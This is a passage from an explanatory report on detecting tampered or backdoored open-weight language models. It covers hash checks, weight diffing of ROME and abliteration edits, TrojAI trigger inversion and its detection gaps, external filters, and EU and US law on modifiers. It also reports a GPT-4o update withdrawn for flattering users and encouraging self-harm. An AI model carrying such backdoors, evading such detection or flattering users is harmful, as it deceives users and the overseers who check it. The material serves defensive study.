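Software can hash the weights in memory at intervals and reload them from a signed file if the hash has changed. This finds even tiny changes, but the model may give wrong answers between checks. A checksum inside the calculation detects errors sooner. Suppose a table of weights has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so its columns add up to 4 and 6. For the input (1, 1), the output is (3, 7), which adds up to 10. Multiplying the column totals by the input also gives 4 + 6 = 10. If a fault turns the 2 into 2,000, the output adds up to 2,008, but the stored column totals still give 10.

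For a table with 4,096 rows, this adds roughly the work of computing one more row, plus adding up the outputs. The software has to tolerate small differences because computers round their results, so it will miss faults that hardly change the output, which are mostly harmless.

### Comparing a copy with the original

A hash shows that a model has changed but not how. An investigator who has the original can subtract its weights from those of the suspect copy:

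difference = W′ − W

The pattern of differences between the original and altered weights can suggest how the model was altered. Fine-tuning all the weights leaves small changes almost everywhere, while LoRA changes a table of weights by an amount that can be reproduced by multiplying two much smaller tables. Removing one direction should leave a simple pattern that repeats across many tables.

A ROME edit is easier to recognise. In the earlier example, W had rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the edited table had rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). Subtracting W from the edited table gives rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), both multiples of (1, 0), which was the key for the edited subject. An investigator could therefore run likely names through the model and look for one whose key matches. In real models the formula also adjusts the key for ordinary text, so the investigator would have to allow for that.

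Subtracting the original model's weights from the copy's is less useful when someone has also compressed the copy, because compression changes nearly every weight. The investigator can instead run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations. If someone has removed the refusal direction, the activations should differ mainly on harmful requests, and mainly along that direction. But this comparison may miss a backdoor unless an input contains its trigger, whereas comparing weights doesn't depend on the choice of inputs.

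A user who has the original model can reverse an edit by reloading the original. Otherwise, an investigator has to guess which part of a table came from the edit. In the small example, the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1) give no sign that the table was changed. Even if the rank-one form of a ROME edit reveals the edited layer, removing the suspicious pattern might undo the edit but could also remove something essential to the original model.

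A platform could run such comparisons automatically whenever an uploader names the starting model. Someone would still need to interpret the results, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights. Uploaders can also name the wrong starting model or none. Casper and colleagues list methods for tracing where models came from among the open technical problems for open-weight models.

### Searching for backdoors without an original

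A buyer often has only the finished model and no clean copy or training data. The US intelligence programme TrojAI, which began in 2020, paid several teams to find backdoors under roughly these conditions. The programme's staff built clean and backdoored models, kept some of them secret, and ran each team's detector on them.

The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It usually needs a collection of clean and backdoored models to learn from. Since the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, some detectors first sort the weights. The method is fast, but it works best on small models because the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out in large ones.

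Trigger inversion starts with the bad behaviour and searches for a small change to the input that would cause it across many examples. If the search finds a suspiciously simple change, the model may have a backdoor. This takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, particularly as the models got larger.

The evaluators measured detectors by ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In one test on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors all scored 1. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the score fell to about 0.5.

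An earlier test with question-answering models gave a better result. The typical score fell by less than 0.05 for weaker backdoors, so weak backdoors are not always harder to find. The 12-model result is still worrying, because an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may not need it to work every time.

ROC-AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice, because most models presumably have no planted backdoor. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models on a website have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. It will flag 90 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct.

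False alarms were a persistent problem for TrojAI. A detector may wrongly flag a shortcut the model learned in ordinary training, such as associating cows with grass, as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. The warning is partly correct, since an attacker may be able to exploit the shortcut, but it would be wrong to accuse the developer of sabotage.

Seeing the trigger might help an investigator decide whether a model has been altered, but reconstructed triggers are often unrecognisable. One team used image-generating AI to make them clearer, then asked 100 people to match the results to one of eight descriptions. 92% chose correctly for a clownfish trigger, but only 5% did for a texture like elephant skin.

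Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of the models they had trained on. A method for images often needed a lot of further work before it could handle language. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, probably because their mistakes differed.

A trigger is much easier to recognise inside a model once someone knows what it is. The evaluators trained linear probes to distinguish activations with the trigger from those without it. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the bad response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. A host could use such a probe to block a known trigger, but training it requires examples that an ordinary buyer will not have.

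Nobody has a dependable way to remove a backdoor completely. Methods from the TrojAI programme could weaken one while preserving most of the model's ability, but could not guarantee its removal. Discarding a model suspected of having a backdoor is usually better than trying to repair it. The problem is most serious for large language models, which have too many possible triggers for a full search to be practical. TrojAI hardly tested models with more than seven billion parameters, so its best results are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

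### Filters outside the model

Companies put filters around the models they host to check requests and answers. These filters have their own weights, so removing the main model's refusals doesn't change them. If an insider replaced the main model with an abliterated version, the filters could still block many harmful answers.

Filters are much less useful against planted facts and backdoors. When the bank's model in the earlier example approves a loan because of a secret phrase, the answer looks like any other approval, so a filter for weapons instructions would not block it.

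Anyone who holds the weights can switch the filters off, but developers may still want to release the filters with an open-weight model so that honest businesses can use them to protect their customers.

A host can also correct its mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b this way, because people were downloading its weights more than three million times a month.

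### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of serious harm across the EU market. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

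Removing refusals takes far less compute than this. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of which is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Running 500 prompts of 100 tokens through the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 7 × 10¹⁵ in total. Even if those operations counted as training, the total would be 300 million times smaller than a third of the original training compute.

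If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. An edit that needs little compute falls far below both thresholds.

For now, people who abliterate models are probably not providers under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the one-third computing threshold, and that most fine-tuning will not. The threshold is only indicative, so someone could argue that removing refusals changes a model's systemic risk enough to count. But the guidelines say that a developer cannot escape the systemic-risk rules by pointing to its safeguards. This suggests that the Commission judges risk mainly by what a model can do, which removing refusals barely changes. The guidelines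 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Someone who alters a model purely for private use is even less likely to be covered, because the provider rules apply to models supplied in the course of commercial activity. A website that only hosts the file is not the provider either. In the guidelines' example, the provider is the developer who uploaded the model.

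The original developer may therefore have the strongest legal reason to consider small alterations. The guidelines justify the one-third threshold partly on the ground that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. Removing refusals takes little compute and is foreseeable, so a developer that releases a model with systemic risk arguably has to consider it. That developer must also protect its model against theft and misuse, even if the weights are open.

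American state laws on frontier AI concentrate on the largest developers. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, says both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois has adopted very similar definitions and also requires independent audits.

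An altered copy of a smaller open-weight model is therefore outside all three laws. It is less clear whether they cover an altered copy of a larger one, because the original model took enough computing power to qualify but the person who altered it did not supply that power. The Illinois bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model with the required amount, and the most natural reading excludes someone who makes an edit that takes little computing power. Cooley nevertheless advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered.

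The state laws address some tampering inside companies. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. It also requires developers to report unauthorised access, modification or theft of a frontier model's weights if it leads to death or injury. The first requirement does not cover weights that a company has already published.

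An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, addressed the problem more directly. In the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, "post-training modification" explicitly included removing a model's safeguards. The governor vetoed the bill, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts, but the definition shows that a law can name the removal of safeguards instead of relying on how much computing power someone used. A federal bill introduced in July, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

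From January 2027, another Californian law, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, will forbid websites that offer model weights for download from knowingly hosting generative AI systems that do not add the required disclosures that their output is AI-generated. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, notes that this applies whether or not the site charges for the download. The provision does not address whether a model refuses harmful requests.

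The California Legislature's frontier law, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation may then be necessary. For now, someone who uses an altered model to commit fraud or plan an attack can still face prosecution for that crime, but these AI laws place few duties on the person who altered it.
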